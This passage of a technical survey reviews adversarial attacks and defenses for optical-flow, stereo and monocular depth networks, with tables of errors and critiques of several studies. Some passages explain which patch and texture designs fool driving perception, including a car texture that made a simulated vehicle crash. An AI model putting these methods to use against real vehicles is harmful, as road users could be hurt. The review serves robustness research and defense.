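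$$I^R_{adv}(x,y)=I^R(x,y)+P(x,y),\qquad I^L_{adv}(x,y)=I^L(x,y)+P\big(x-D(x,y),\,y\big)$$

If the disparity is 20 pixels, column 500 of the left image receives the same change as column 480 of the right, so the two views of each point differ in color no more than before the attack. The attack does not change areas that only one camera sees. Even with these restrictions, 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.03 or 0.06 badly misled the tested stereo networks.

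For comparison with their own defense, they fine-tuned the stereo networks PSMNet, GANet and LEAStereo for 20 epochs on KITTI images altered by three steps of PGD. These training attacks changed the two images independently, so the networks trained on color mismatches that a physical attacker can't easily create. The test attack kept the colors matched between the images, and training on that attack would be a more natural way to prepare for it.

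Cheng, Healey and Wu prefer to change the network, because they consider adversarial training slow, harmful to accuracy and prone to overfitting to one attack. Their network matches the two images by comparing simple brightness patterns instead of learned features. For each pixel, the census transform records which neighbors are at least as bright as it is, and the matching score counts how many of these yes-or-no answers differ between the images. If the attack can change each pixel by at most 0.03, it can close a brightness gap of at most 0.06, so it can flip the answer for a neighbor 0.04 brighter than the center but not for one 0.10 brighter. Another part of the network still uses learned features of the left image to fill in plain or hidden surfaces.

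The reported resistance to attack is much stronger at a comparable accuracy, but part of it may come from the attack being hard to compute. A yes-or-no comparison of pixel brightness has no useful gradient, so a steep S-shaped curve with a constant of 100,000 replaces it. If the constant multiplies the brightness difference, as the description implies, the curve is flat for almost any two pixels that differ visibly. The attack then gets almost no gradient from the matching part of the network. A gentler curve, or a search that doesn't need gradients, would be a fairer test.

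### Universal perturbations in stereo

Fine-tuning on perturbations computed for individual image pairs prepares a network for an attacker who can compute a new one for every frame. An attacker who can't do that needs a universal perturbation, one that works across images. Small universal perturbations had little effect on flow networks, but stereo networks were more vulnerable. Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, computed a single set of perturbations that significantly changes the estimated geometry when added to any stereo pair in a dataset.

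Berger and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on attacked images with changing the network's architecture. Networks built from more robust components reduced the effect of the attacks by up to 60.5 percent, which the researchers say rivals networks trained with "costly adversarial data augmentation". The redesigned networks also became 70 percent more robust on average to ordinary image corruptions. This result and the one with brightness patterns suggest that how a stereo network compares its two images matters about as much as the attacks it trains on.

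A universal perturbation is the same in every image, so a network fine-tuned on one can learn to recognize and ignore that pattern without becoming robust to others, much as the toy network learned to cancel its one perturbation. A convincing test of robustness therefore needs a second universal pattern, optimized against the fine-tuned network.

### Training on random snow

*Distracting Downpour*, by Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, attacks flow networks with simulated weather. The attack places thousands of particles in a three-dimensional scene, so that snowflakes disappear behind objects and move correctly when the camera moves. It then optimizes each particle's position, color and transparency to make the network output zero flow, and the result looks like ordinary snow to a human observer.

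They retrained RAFT with randomly placed snow instead of these attacks. They added the snow to none, half or all of the frames from one version of Sintel, an animated film with known motion. The table gives the mean distance in pixels between RAFT's outputs on the same frames with and without weather. They tested the random snow and the optimized weather on different frames, so only figures within a column are comparable.

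| Frames with snow in training | Random snow | Optimized snow | Optimized rain | Optimized sparks | Optimized fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 9.93 | 8.02 | 8.47 | 0.87 |
| Half | 0.91 | 3.76 | 5.96 | 5.68 | 0.93 |
| All | 0.83 | 3.48 | 5.61 | 5.49 | 1.04 |

Training RAFT with random snow in half of the frames removed about 60 percent of the damage from optimized snow. It also removed about a third of the damage from sparks and reduced the effect of rain by a quarter, although RAFT had trained on neither. Robustness to fog, which consists of large soft particles, didn't improve. Accuracy on clean frames hardly changed.

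Training on random snow protects against optimized snow, which is surprising because training on random noise doesn't protect against optimized noise. Schmalfuss and colleagues point to FlowFormer, a flow network that trains with random noise and is still highly vulnerable to norm-bounded attacks. The difference may arise because random noise barely affects stereo networks, leaving little for training to correct, while random snow already shifts RAFT's output by about 4 pixels. Optimized snow also stays close to random snow, since the attack penalizes large changes in the particles' positions.

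Schmalfuss and colleagues avoided adversarial training because it takes much longer and often lowers clean accuracy. Optimizing the snow for Sintel's test frames alone can take several days on a fast graphics card. Random particles are therefore a sensible first choice for weather, and a network trained on them could later be fine-tuned on a few optimized scenes.

A network that is robust to norm-bounded perturbations isn't necessarily robust to weather, or vice versa. Under an L2 attack, FlowFormer's output moved by 14.68 pixels, the most of any network in the comparison, but under optimized snow it moved by only 7.10 pixels, the least of any. The output of the older FlowNet2 moved by 11.77 pixels under the L2 attack and 16.83 under snow. Training only on small pixel changes may therefore not make a network more robust to snow.

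### Little follow-up for flow

Few researchers seem to have continued Schrodi and colleagues' training experiments. Work on the robustness of flow networks has mostly produced new attacks and benchmarks. For example, *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* compares its own benchmark, which includes video compression errors and different frame rates, with RobustSpring and with FlowBench, which also covers adversarial attacks. Better benchmarks make hardened networks easier to evaluate, but the effect of adversarial training on designs newer than RAFT, such as FlowFormer, remains largely unknown.

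Meanwhile, attacks have moved further from the perturbations in these experiments. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attaches nine infrared lights to a moving plate, using light that people can't see but many cameras record. Flow networks rely on an object keeping roughly the same brightness from one frame to the next, and the lights break this assumption by switching between dim and bright. The paper uses a genetic algorithm to search for harmful brightness patterns, because gradients can't be computed through a real lamp and camera. It then trains a small network to produce the next pattern quickly enough for a camera recording 30 frames per second.

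Training with perturbations limited to 0.02 includes nothing like these flashes, which change a few small spots by a large amount and differ between the two frames. Training could imitate them by pasting bright spots onto moving objects and choosing their brightness separately for each frame. The correct flow would stay the same because the spots move with the object.

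## Patches against flow and stereo networks

Fine-tuning on norm-bounded attacks prepares a network for an attacker who can alter the camera's images, but an attacker using a printed patch doesn't need that access. For flow networks, the clearest gains against patches came without adversarial examples. Schrodi and colleagues traced the patches' effect to a long-standing problem in motion estimation, redesigned one network to handle it, and trained that network on ordinary rendered scenes. Stereo networks face a similar problem, but patches still fool recent designs, and training on patches has had mixed results.

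### Tracing the damage to the correlation layer

Ranjan and colleagues found that patches mislead some flow networks far more than others. The vulnerable networks had an encoder-decoder design, as depth networks do. Networks with a spatial pyramid, which estimate motion on a shrunken image and refine it at higher resolutions, were more robust, as were classical algorithms with no learned parts. Ranjan and colleagues therefore attributed the vulnerability to the encoder-decoder design.

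Schrodi and colleagues first corrected a mistake in those tests. Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the input images for FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from how they were scaled in training. With the right scaling, FlowNetC's error under a patch 102 pixels wide fell from 94.51 to 52.66 pixels, and FlowNet2's from 27.59 to 12.40. FlowNetC's error was still far above the 11.50 pixels it has without a patch.

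FlowNetS is an encoder-decoder network like FlowNetC but has no correlation layer. The same kind of patch raised its error only from 14.33 to 17.35 pixels, so the encoder-decoder design can't be the root cause of FlowNetC's vulnerability.

For a position x in the first frame and a candidate shift d, the correlation layer computes the score

$$s(x,d)=f_1(x)\cdot f_2(x+d)$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the lists of features that the encoder computes for the two frames. On an ordinary surface, the score is clearly highest at the correct shift. But each feature list depends only on a limited window of the image, its receptive field, which in FlowNetC is 31 × 31 pixels.

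Suppose a patch 102 pixels wide has vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, and it sits at the same place in both frames, so the correct shift is zero. Along the patch's middle row, a 31-pixel window fits entirely inside it at 72 positions. Moving the window sideways by 8 pixels within the patch gives exactly the same picture, so a window near the middle matches equally well at up to nine sideways shifts, from −32 to 32 pixels in steps of 8. Vertical shifts also match, because the stripes look the same higher up and lower down. Nothing in the window distinguishes the correct shift from the others.

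This is a form of the aperture problem. Someone who watches a striped surface through a small hole can't tell whether it has moved by one stripe, by two or not at all. Schrodi and colleagues argue that the layers after the correlation layer spread this ambiguous signal into the surrounding image, making the flow wrong far beyond the patch.

### Replacing features and drawing stripes

To test this explanation, Schrodi and colleagues pasted a patch of random noise into both frames and saved the features that FlowNetC computed. They then pasted an adversarial patch of the same size at the same place and replaced the new features with the saved ones, at one point in the network at a time.

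| Features replaced | End-point error |
|---|---|
| None | 25.95 pixels |
| Encoder output, before the correlation layer | 11.31 pixels |
| Output of the correlation layer | 12.67 pixels |
| Side path around the correlation layer | 28.36 pixels |

Replacing the correlation scores removed about nine tenths of the added error. Replacing the encoder output necessarily worked too, because it is the input to the correlation layer. Replacing the side path made no useful difference. In FlowNetC, a statistical measure of distance between attacked and unattacked features rose from 0.246 before the correlation layer to 3.331 after it, while the distances in PWC-Net and RAFT stayed about the same.

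If repetition causes the damage, a patch should work without optimization. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of thin black and white vertical stripes and moved it across each KITTI image pair in steps of 25 pixels. The table gives the mean end-point error, in pixels, for patches 102 pixels wide, which cover about 2 percent of the image. The "worst place" is the position with the highest error in each image pair.

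| Network | No patch | Optimized patch, worst place | Striped patch, median place | Striped patch, worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 | 14.64 | 20.10 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 | 12.08 | 21.63 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 12.02 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 5.49 | 8.69 |

On FlowNetC, the stripes did nearly as much damage as the optimized patch, and slightly more at a width of 153 pixels. They also did more damage than the optimized patch to FlowNetS, FlowNet2 and RAFT. The optimization therefore missed stronger patches for these networks, so its results are only a lower bound on the damage a patch can do. At the median patch location, RAFT's error is lower with the patch than without it. The correct flow under the patch is zero, which RAFT estimates well, and the patch may cover pixels whose flow is harder to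 estimate.

The stripes worked with several color pairs, but the damage grew steeply with the contrast between the two colors. Thicker stripes did less damage, as the explanation predicts, since a pattern that repeats less often produces fewer equal matches. Horizontal and vertical stripes did more damage than slanted ones.

### A wider receptive field

PWC-Net and RAFT also have correlation layers, but their receptive fields at the first such layer are 631 and 106 pixels wide. Fields that wide usually include some of the scene around the patch, which can help identify the correct match among the equal ones. Schrodi and colleagues therefore rebuilt FlowNetC's encoder and called the result Robust FlowNetC.

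A layer with filters k pixels wide increases the receptive field by (k − 1) · j, where j is the distance in image pixels between neighboring positions in the layer's input. Each layer that halves the resolution doubles j for the layers after it. Both encoders start with a layer that has filters 7 pixels wide and halves the resolution.

- FlowNetC has two more layers with filters 5 pixels wide. The first adds 4 · 2 = 8 pixels and the second 4 · 4 = 16, so the field is 7 + 8 + 16 = 31 pixels wide.
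- Robust FlowNetC has four layers at each of three resolutions, and every filter after the first is 3 pixels wide. The rest of the first group adds 12 pixels, the second group 4 + 24 and the third 8 + 48, so the field is 103 pixels wide.

They trained it with RAFT's recipe, including the optimizer, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation. Training ran for 600,000 steps on FlyingChairs and 300,000 on FlyingThings3D, two datasets of rendered scenes. It used no adversarial attacks and no KITTI data.

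With the striped patch at the worst place, the new network's error was 13.08 pixels, compared with 46.12 for FlowNetC. The error without a patch also fell, from 11.50 pixels to 9.95. The patch therefore adds about 3 pixels to the new network's error, compared with almost 35 for FlowNetC. Making a striped patch doesn't require gradients, so this test also rules out the possibility that the new network merely makes the attacker's gradients useless. After a search over more than 20 patches, an optimized patch raised the new network's error to 12.16 pixels.

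Robust FlowNetC also correctly estimated the patch's movement and change of size between frames, but not its rotation. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the improvement with patches optimized for each network. These patches changed the predicted flow outside the patch by an average of 73.74 pixels for FlowNetC, 1.78 for Robust FlowNetC and 0.33 for RAFT.

Schrodi and colleagues also trained versions with receptive fields of 19 to 103 pixels. A wider field generally meant less damage, but the versions with fields of 31 and 87 pixels didn't follow this trend. Both used filters 5 pixels wide, so field width isn't the only thing that matters. Dilation, which spaces out the pixels that each filter reads, also widens the field. With the strongest dilation, the error without a patch rose to 18.81 pixels. An optimized patch raised it to 23.4 and a patch of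 random noise to 23.32, so almost all the remaining damage came from covering part of the scene.

Window size doesn't fully explain Robust FlowNetC's resistance to patches. A 103-pixel window is just wide enough to reach past the edge of a 102-pixel patch from any position, but it fits inside a 153-pixel patch along the middle row. Even so, the network's error with the larger striped patch was only 13.64 pixels. Its later layers probably help by favoring matches that agree with the surroundings.

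The redesign protects only against patches. Norm-bounded perturbations still badly distorted Robust FlowNetC's output, so Schrodi and colleagues included that network in their adversarial fine-tuning.

### Making RAFT vulnerable

Robust FlowNetC differs from FlowNetC in both its encoder and its training, so comparing them doesn't show which change made it robust. A reverse experiment helps separate the two effects. Schrodi and colleagues gave RAFT the original FlowNetC encoder and removed RAFT's context encoder, which processes only the first frame and guides the refinement of the flow. They trained every version with RAFT's own recipe.

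| Encoder before the correlation layer | Context encoder | No patch | Striped patch, worst place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT's | yes | 5.86 | 8.69 |
| RAFT's | no | 6.88 | 10.09 |
| FlowNetC's | yes | 5.84 | 10.50 |
| FlowNetC's | no | 6.33 | 19.12 |

With both changes, the error under the patch more than doubled. RAFT's recipe alone evidently doesn't make a network robust, because the vulnerable version also used it. This supports the explanation based on receptive fields.

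However, each change alone did little harm. RAFT with FlowNetC's encoder has a matching window of only 31 pixels, yet the patch raised its error by less than 5 pixels as long as the context encoder was there. The refinement steps can probably use the context encoder's features to find the patch's edges, then use the surrounding flow to choose between equally good matches. Even the most vulnerable RAFT variant did much better than FlowNetC, so the layers after the correlation layer must also limit the damage.

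RAFT with FlowNetC's encoder was as accurate on clean images as the original RAFT, so its error without a patch did not reveal its vulnerability. A developer who tested only clean images could have chosen it for being simpler.

### Repetition with gaps

Stereo networks search for matches only along a row, but repetition confuses that search as well, just as the slats of a fence can confuse view reconstruction. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write the ambiguity as

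$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)$$

where C is the cost of matching pixel x at disparity d, s is the width of the repeating unit and n is any whole number.

Yet plain repetition barely affected RAFT-Stereo, a stereo relative of RAFT. In an example by Xing and colleagues, the network estimated the distance to a repeating patch as 7.1 m when it was actually 7 m. Adding blank horizontal strips between the repeated tiles changed the estimate only to 7.2 m, but vertical strips raised it to 12.7 m and a grid of both raised it to 14.1 m. Equally good matches therefore only partly explain the attack on this network, which evidently has enough context to choose among them when nothing else disturbs the match.

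*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes PatchHunter, which builds a patch by choosing one option for each of nine properties, such as texture, color, blur, repetition and holes. There are about 44,000 possible combinations. A reinforcement-learning agent makes the choices, and its reward is the share of wrong pixels inside the patch. PatchHunter needs only the network's outputs and finishes within 800 tries.

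The patches covered about 9 percent of the image, over four times the share of the 102-pixel flow patch. With the best patterns, nine stereo networks gave wrong estimates for between 62 and 90 percent of the pixels in the patch. Liu and colleagues write that all these patterns share dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges, but in their own list seven of the nine patterns have dense holes, eight have repetition, eight have no blur, and only five have all three.

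Repetition does help patches transfer between networks, though. Patches that Liu and colleagues optimized pixel by pixel seldom worked on networks other than the one they were made for. When the attack targeted the encoder's features, the new network got fewer than a tenth of the patch's pixels wrong in 85 percent of transfers. Tiling the patch with one optimized block cut that share to 19 percent. PatchHunter's patterns also fooled three conventional stereo algorithms with no learned parts, so the weakness is not specific to neural networks.

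Liu and colleagues attribute the effect of the holes to stereo methods' smoothness assumption, which is that neighboring pixels usually have similar depths. Geometry adds another difficulty. If the patch is 10 m away and the background 30 m, the background moves by 26 pixels relative to the patch between the two images, as it did behind the pasted car, so a hole 15 pixels wide shows a completely different strip of background in each image.

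In a physical test on a vehicle with stereo cameras, a PatchHunter patch made the estimates wrong for 91 percent of its pixels at 2 to 4 m and 22 percent at 8 to 10 m. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) covered a whole simulated car with an optimized texture and tested it on five stereo networks, including PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo. When they passed the resulting estimates to Apollo, an open-source driving system, it hit the textured car in 62 to 76 percent of runs and never hit the ordinary car. They did not test any defenses.

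### Training stereo networks on patches

The most direct form of adversarial training would run PatchHunter at every training step. Liu and colleagues ruled this out because it would take too much computation. At 800 tries per step, a run of 6,000 steps would need 4.8 million evaluations of the network.

Liu and colleagues instead used PGD for adversarial training of PSMNet, RAFT-Stereo and Mocha, a stereo network from 2024. At each training step, PGD altered a patch 20 times to disturb the features that the network matches, and the network then trained on the result. The disparity maps of PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo became unusable, and a lower learning rate didn't help. Mocha still worked well on clean images but remained vulnerable to the patterns that PatchHunter had already found. The evidence consists of example disparity maps, without error figures.

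The training patches were probably weak. Each of the 20 steps had a size of 0.003, so with ordinary PGD a pixel value could move by at most 0.06. A patch that starts as noise or plain gray can't turn into sharp black and white tiles within that range. For their own pixel-by-pixel attacks, Liu and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 steps. Mocha was therefore unlikely to have trained on anything like PatchHunter's patterns, and its result is weak evidence of what stronger training patches would achieve.

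Liu and colleagues don't explain why the other two networks collapsed. Weak patches don't account for it, and the learning rate and number of steps can't be the whole cause, because the same settings worked in their next experiment.

In that experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the networks on PatchHunter-style patterns without any search. Every training patch had dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges, and its other properties were random. They then tested the networks on the old patterns and ran PatchHunter again to find new ones. The table gives the percentage of wrong pixels, with the best attack on the original networks for comparison.

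| Network | Original network, best pattern | Fine-tuned, clean images | Fine-tuned, old patterns | Fine-tuned, new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 84.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 33.7 |
| RAFT-Stereo | 85.8 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 30.8 |
| Mocha | 89.6 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 28.5 |

After the networks were trained on random patterns, the old patterns almost completely stopped working. New patterns found by searching against the retrained networks still made about 30 percent of pixels wrong, but that is 60 to 68 percent less than the same search achieved against the original networks. Training on random patterns is not strictly adversarial training, but it helped far more than training on PGD patches.

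Liu and colleagues conclude that even if training covered every pattern in their collection, attackers could still find weaknesses by adding new kinds of pattern. They didn't test this. The new pattern PatchHunter found against PSMNet was a chessboard with widely spaced holes, while every training patch had dense ones, so the weakness came from a gap in the choice of training patches. Randomizing all nine properties during training would close that gap and show whether the remaining errors come from too little variety or from something harder to fix.

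### Training where the matches are equal

An ambiguous pattern can produce contradictory training examples. Suppose the same tiles, repeating every 15 pixels, appear in two training scenes, with a true disparity of 40 pixels in one and 25 in the other. A window inside the patch looks identical in both scenes, and so do the matching scores around it. A network that relies on that window must predict the same disparity for both scenes. The single prediction that minimizes squared error is 32.5 pixels, which is wrong in both. More such examples don't help, because the window doesn't contain the information needed to determine the disparity.

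To get both scenes right, the network has to carry the unambiguous disparity at the patch's outline inward. Widening a flow network's receptive field gives it access to such evidence, which explains why ordinary training was enough for Robust FlowNetC. The network could learn from rendered scenes to use this evidence, without anyone having to guess which pattern an attacker would print. Adversarial training can change how a network weighs the evidence it receives, but it can't restore evidence that the network's design cuts off.

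That limit doesn't seem to be what holds stereo networks back. After fine-tuning, PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo got fewer than 2 percent of pixels wrong on the old patterns, so the image pairs must contain enough information, and the existing designs can use it. But what the networks learned was partly tied to the training patterns, as the results on the widely spaced holes showed.

A wider view alone is also unlikely to solve the problem in stereo. PSMNet already pools features over large regions of the image, but PatchHunter made its estimates wrong over 84 percent of the patch. Monster, a 2025 network that combines stereo matching with a monocular depth network, did only somewhat better, at 75 percent. The redesigned stereo networks that resisted perturbations of the whole image might do better, but their tests didn't include patterns of this kind.

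The flow and stereo figures also differ in the area they cover, which is the whole image for Schrodi and colleagues and only the inside of the patch for Liu and colleagues. A 102-pixel patch covers about 2 percent of the image, so even an error of 50 pixels everywhere inside it would add only about 1 pixel to the whole-image average. The flow maps that Schrodi and colleagues show for the robust networks have the correct zero motion inside the patch, but the averages alone would not be enough to establish this.

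## Hardened depth networks under attacks they were not trained on

A chessboard with widely spaced holes fooled a stereo network that had been trained on dense holes. On the road, a hardened depth network could face attacks that differ more from those in its training. An attacker may change the image in a different way, put the pattern on a different car or cover the whole car with it. Cheng and colleagues tested some of these changes on networks they had hardened by view reconstruction.

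### Strong changes to a few pixels, faint changes to all of them

Each network has two hardened versions. The area-trained version was trained against an attack that changed up to a tenth of the pasted car's pixels by any amount. The PGD-trained version was trained against an attack that changed every pixel of the car by up to 0.1. Each test attack was then run in 100 random street scenes, with the car 5 to 30 m away. The table gives the mean depth error in meters, relative to the same network's output on the unattacked scene. The patch covers a tenth of the car, at its center.

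| Attack | Monodepth2: original | Area-trained | PGD-trained | DepthHints: original | Area-trained | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 of the car's pixels | 4.71 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 1/10 | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 3.19 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 1/5 | 8.83 | 0.34 | 2.33 | 4.77 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 1/3 | 9.99 | 0.52 | 4.32 | 6.03 | 0.48 | 1.45 |
| PGD, limit 0.05 | 4.74 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 3.11 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
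| PGD, limit 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 1.38 | 6.44 | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| PGD, limit 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 3.81 | 18.37 | 3.09 | 6.14 |
| Patch | 2.71 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Area training protected Monodepth2 against PGD almost as well as PGD training did, and protected it much better against large area-limited attacks. When an attack altered a third of the pixels, the PGD-trained network had eight times the error of the area-trained one, and its depth estimates were off by more than a factor of 1.25 at 49 percent of pixels. The area-trained network held up even though this attack altered more than three times as many pixels as the attacks it was trained on.

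Both training attacks can change the car by the same amount on average, since one can change a tenth of the values by 1 and the other, PGD, can change all of them by 0.1. They differ in the largest change to a single pixel. A white dot on black paint changes a pixel by about 0.9, nine times the largest change in the PGD training.

A simplified example shows how a network could resist faint changes and still fail on strong ones. PGD with a limit of 0.1 can change the difference in brightness between two neighboring pixels by at most 0.2. A filter that ignores contrasts up to 0.2 would therefore not react to any such pattern on a plain black panel, but it would react to the white dot. Area training can't teach a network to ignore strong contrasts instead, because it would then miss the license plates, lights and outlines it needs to recognize the car. The network probably has to learn to weigh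 a local pattern against the rest of the car, such as its outline and its size in the image. That evidence should also help against faint patterns.

Cheng and colleagues explain the result differently, arguing that PGD attacks with a high limit resemble area-limited ones because both make large changes to single pixels. This fits the finding that the area-trained Monodepth2 did better than the PGD-trained one at a limit of 0.2. It doesn't explain why area training also removed 83 percent of the error at a limit of 0.05, where the changes are faintest. The training target also matters, since contrastive training on the same attacks gave no such protection.

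DepthHints shows the same asymmetry in a weaker form. With a third of the pixels altered, the PGD-trained version had three times the error of the area-trained one. Under PGD with a limit of 0.2, the area-trained version had half the error of the PGD-trained one, but only 60 percent of its pixels stayed within a factor of 1.25, against 68 percent for the PGD-trained version. The PGD-trained version had fewer bad pixels, but those pixels had much larger errors. Which version is better under that attack depends on whether fewer very large errors are worse than more moderate ones.

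The two versions did equally well under the patch attack, but this is little reason to be indifferent between them, because the patch was a fairly weak attack. On the original Monodepth2, it did less than half as much damage as scattered changes to the same number of pixels.

The patch result also shows a weakness in the tests. A patch on a tenth of the car is allowed under an area limit of one tenth, so the strongest area-limited attack must do at least as much damage as the patch. On the area-trained networks, the area-limited attack used in the tests did less, with an error of 0.25 m against the patch's 0.39 m on Monodepth2, and 0.27 m against 0.46 m on DepthHints. The search for scattered changes evidently missed more harmful ones, so Cheng and colleagues' main result of 0.25 m is a lower bound on the error that such an attacker can cause.

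Cheng and colleagues also attacked the area-trained Monodepth2 under an L2 limit of 24, which allows the attacker to turn 192 pixels from black to white or spread the same energy over the whole car. The error was 13.02 m for the original network and 0.93 m for the hardened one. Under a simulated laser beam, which none of the training attacks resemble, the error was 0.51 m before hardening and 0.49 m after. The beam did little harm to the original network, so this test can't show much either way. They don't expect protection against ordinary disturbances such as a water droplet on the lens, because the training teaches the network to disregard patterns that someone has optimized against it.

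For printed patterns, area training is a better choice than PGD training. PGD training does better by at most 0.15 m, and only at limits of 0.1 or less, but it can do worse by nearly 4 m. Cheng and colleagues did not report a network trained on a mixture of both attacks, which might combine the advantages of both methods.

### New objects, scenes and networks

The car in these tests was the black SUV from the training images. Cheng and colleagues also attacked four objects that the area-trained Monodepth2 had not been trained on, again altering a tenth of the pixels.

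| Object | Original network | Hardened network | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black SUV (used in training) | 6.08 m | 0.25 m | 99 percent |
| Blue sedan | 4.26 m | 0.65 m | 91 percent |
| White sedan | 4.26 m | 1.41 m | 78 percent |
| Gray SUV | 6.38 m | 1.57 m | 89 percent |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 m | 1.62 m | 54 percent |

Hardening removed 64 to 85 percent of the error on the new objects, but the remaining error was 2.6 to 6.5 times as high as on the training car. On the barrier, nearly half the pixels were still badly wrong. Contrastive training did better there, with an error of 0.81 m.

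A similar body shape doesn't seem to help much, since the gray SUV had more than twice the error of the blue sedan. Color may matter more. An attack on a black car can add bright spots but can hardly darken anything, so the network trained mostly on bright spots against dark paint. On a white car, an attack would mostly add dark spots against light paint. This would fit the order of the errors on the three cars, because blue paint is usually darker than gray or white, but three cars are too few to tell.

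These errors suggest that much of the benefit of pasting one photograph is limited to that photograph. The network trained without a pasted car had an error of 0.82 m, which is within the full method's range on unseen objects, though the objects differ. The obvious remedy is to paste many different objects. Cheng and colleagues write that robust training ought to vary the object's image, and their procedure can paste an additional car with almost no extra work, but they used only one car in their training runs.

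Cheng and colleagues tested the same hardened network on indoor photographs from NYU-Depth-v2, and it did well although it had trained only on streets. Under PGD with a limit of 0.1, its error was 0.29 m, compared with 4.60 m for the original network. When an attack altered a twentieth of the pixels, its error was 0.10 m, compared with 1.24 m for the original. Errors in meters are smaller indoors than on a street because rooms are only a few meters deep. A network trained only on streets may also misjudge a room badly even without an attack, and errors measured against its own clean output would not include that mistake.

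Cheng and colleagues hardened ManyDepth separately, so the result shows whether the training method carries over to another design, but not whether a hardened network's robustness does. ManyDepth can use several video frames to estimate depth. The original version was less vulnerable than Monodepth2 to area-limited attacks but more vulnerable to weak PGD attacks.

| Attack on ManyDepth | Original | Hardened |
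|---|---|---|
| 1/20 of the pixels | 1.55 m | 0.22 m |
| 1/10 | 2.68 m | 0.30 m |
| PGD, limit 0.05 | 7.11 m | 1.27 m |
| PGD, limit 0.1 | 9.45 m | 1.61 m |

Hardening reduced ManyDepth's error by 82 to 89 percent, bringing it close to that of the other two networks. Cheng and colleagues give no clean error for the hardened ManyDepth, so it's unclear how hardening affected its accuracy on clean images.

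### A printed patch on a real car

The road test used an attack from the same research group. *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) optimizes a rectangular patch for the rear of a car, adjusting its pattern and four borders together so that the patch shrinks toward the spot where it is most effective. Style transfer, which gives one picture the look of another, makes the pattern resemble rust or dirt.

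They printed a patch that covered a ninth of the car's rear and filmed the car on three routes. The mean depth error on the car was 7.77 m over 1,278 frames with the patch and 0.64 m over 1,291 frames without it. They also converted the depth maps to three-dimensional points and ran an object detector on the points. The detector found the car in 5.2 percent of the frames with the patch and 90.7 percent of those without it.

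Cheng and colleagues later repeated this attack on the area-trained Monodepth2. They published a video and street frames with the depth maps from both networks. In the frames, the hardened network's maps show the car where the original network's maps have a hole. The test included different lighting, road types and driving maneuvers, but they report no depth error or detection rate for the hardened network.

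This gap is surprising, since the group had measured both quantities for the original attack. The pictures are good evidence that the hole disappears in the frames shown, but an error of 1 or 2 m over the whole car wouldn't be visible in them, because a smooth depth map of a car at the wrong distance looks much like a correct one.

The original and hardened networks received the same frames, so both faced the same printed pattern. The pattern clearly worked on the original network, but the test doesn't show what a pattern optimized against the hardened network would do.

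Cheng and colleagues argue that their digital tests imply robustness on the road, because printing, light and camera noise weaken a pattern. Their earlier figures support this premise, since a patch of the same size caused an error of 16.84 m on Monodepth2 in digital scenes with the car 7 m away, and less than half that on the road. But the argument only covers the kinds of pattern in the digital tests, on a flat picture of the car's rear.

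Newer patches are also stronger. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) optimizes the shape of a patch as well as its position and pattern. Its loss puts extra weight on the parts of the car outside the patch, because earlier patches mostly changed the predicted depth of the area they covered. In the paper's tests on the original Monodepth2, the 2022 patch caused an error of 7.19 m and the new patch caused an error of 19.18 m.

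They also attacked one of the hardened networks, apparently the only test of those networks by another group. They report that the attack affected it less than the original network, but that the hardened network made considerable errors on the car even without a patch. The evidence is a single example with three depth maps and no numerical results.

The second finding seems to contradict the clean error of 2.16 m that Cheng and colleagues measured, which was almost the same as before hardening. Both could be true because the clean error is an average over whole street images, and one car covers so little of an image that a large error on it would barely change the average. Zhao and colleagues also don't state which hardened version they used. It may have been one of the contrastive versions, which have much worse clean accuracy. Measuring the hardened network's error on a range of unaltered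 cars would settle the question.

Patches can also make a car look closer. One of the shape-varying patches reduced the estimated distance of a car from 6.77 to 5.05 m, which could make the car behind brake unnecessarily. Zhao and colleagues' full-surface stereo attack has a version with the same aim. Cheng and colleagues' training attack doesn't prepare a network for such patterns, and they report no test against them.

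### What a flat board leaves out

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that training with a flat photograph of the car could cause small errors, but they consider the method realistic. They are probably right for a sticker on a tailgate, but the simplification matters more when the camera sees the car from an angle.

Suppose a car is 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long, and a camera views its rear from 30 degrees to one side, the widest angle used in training. Ignoring perspective, the rear takes up 1.8 · cos 30° = 1.56 m of the visible width, and the side takes up 4.5 · sin 30° = 2.25 m. More than half of the visible width is therefore the side of the car, which a photograph of the rear doesn't contain. The side also recedes by 3.9 m, while the board, turned by the same angle, recedes by only 0.9 m. So the network is trained on the right viewing angles without seeing what a car looks like from them.

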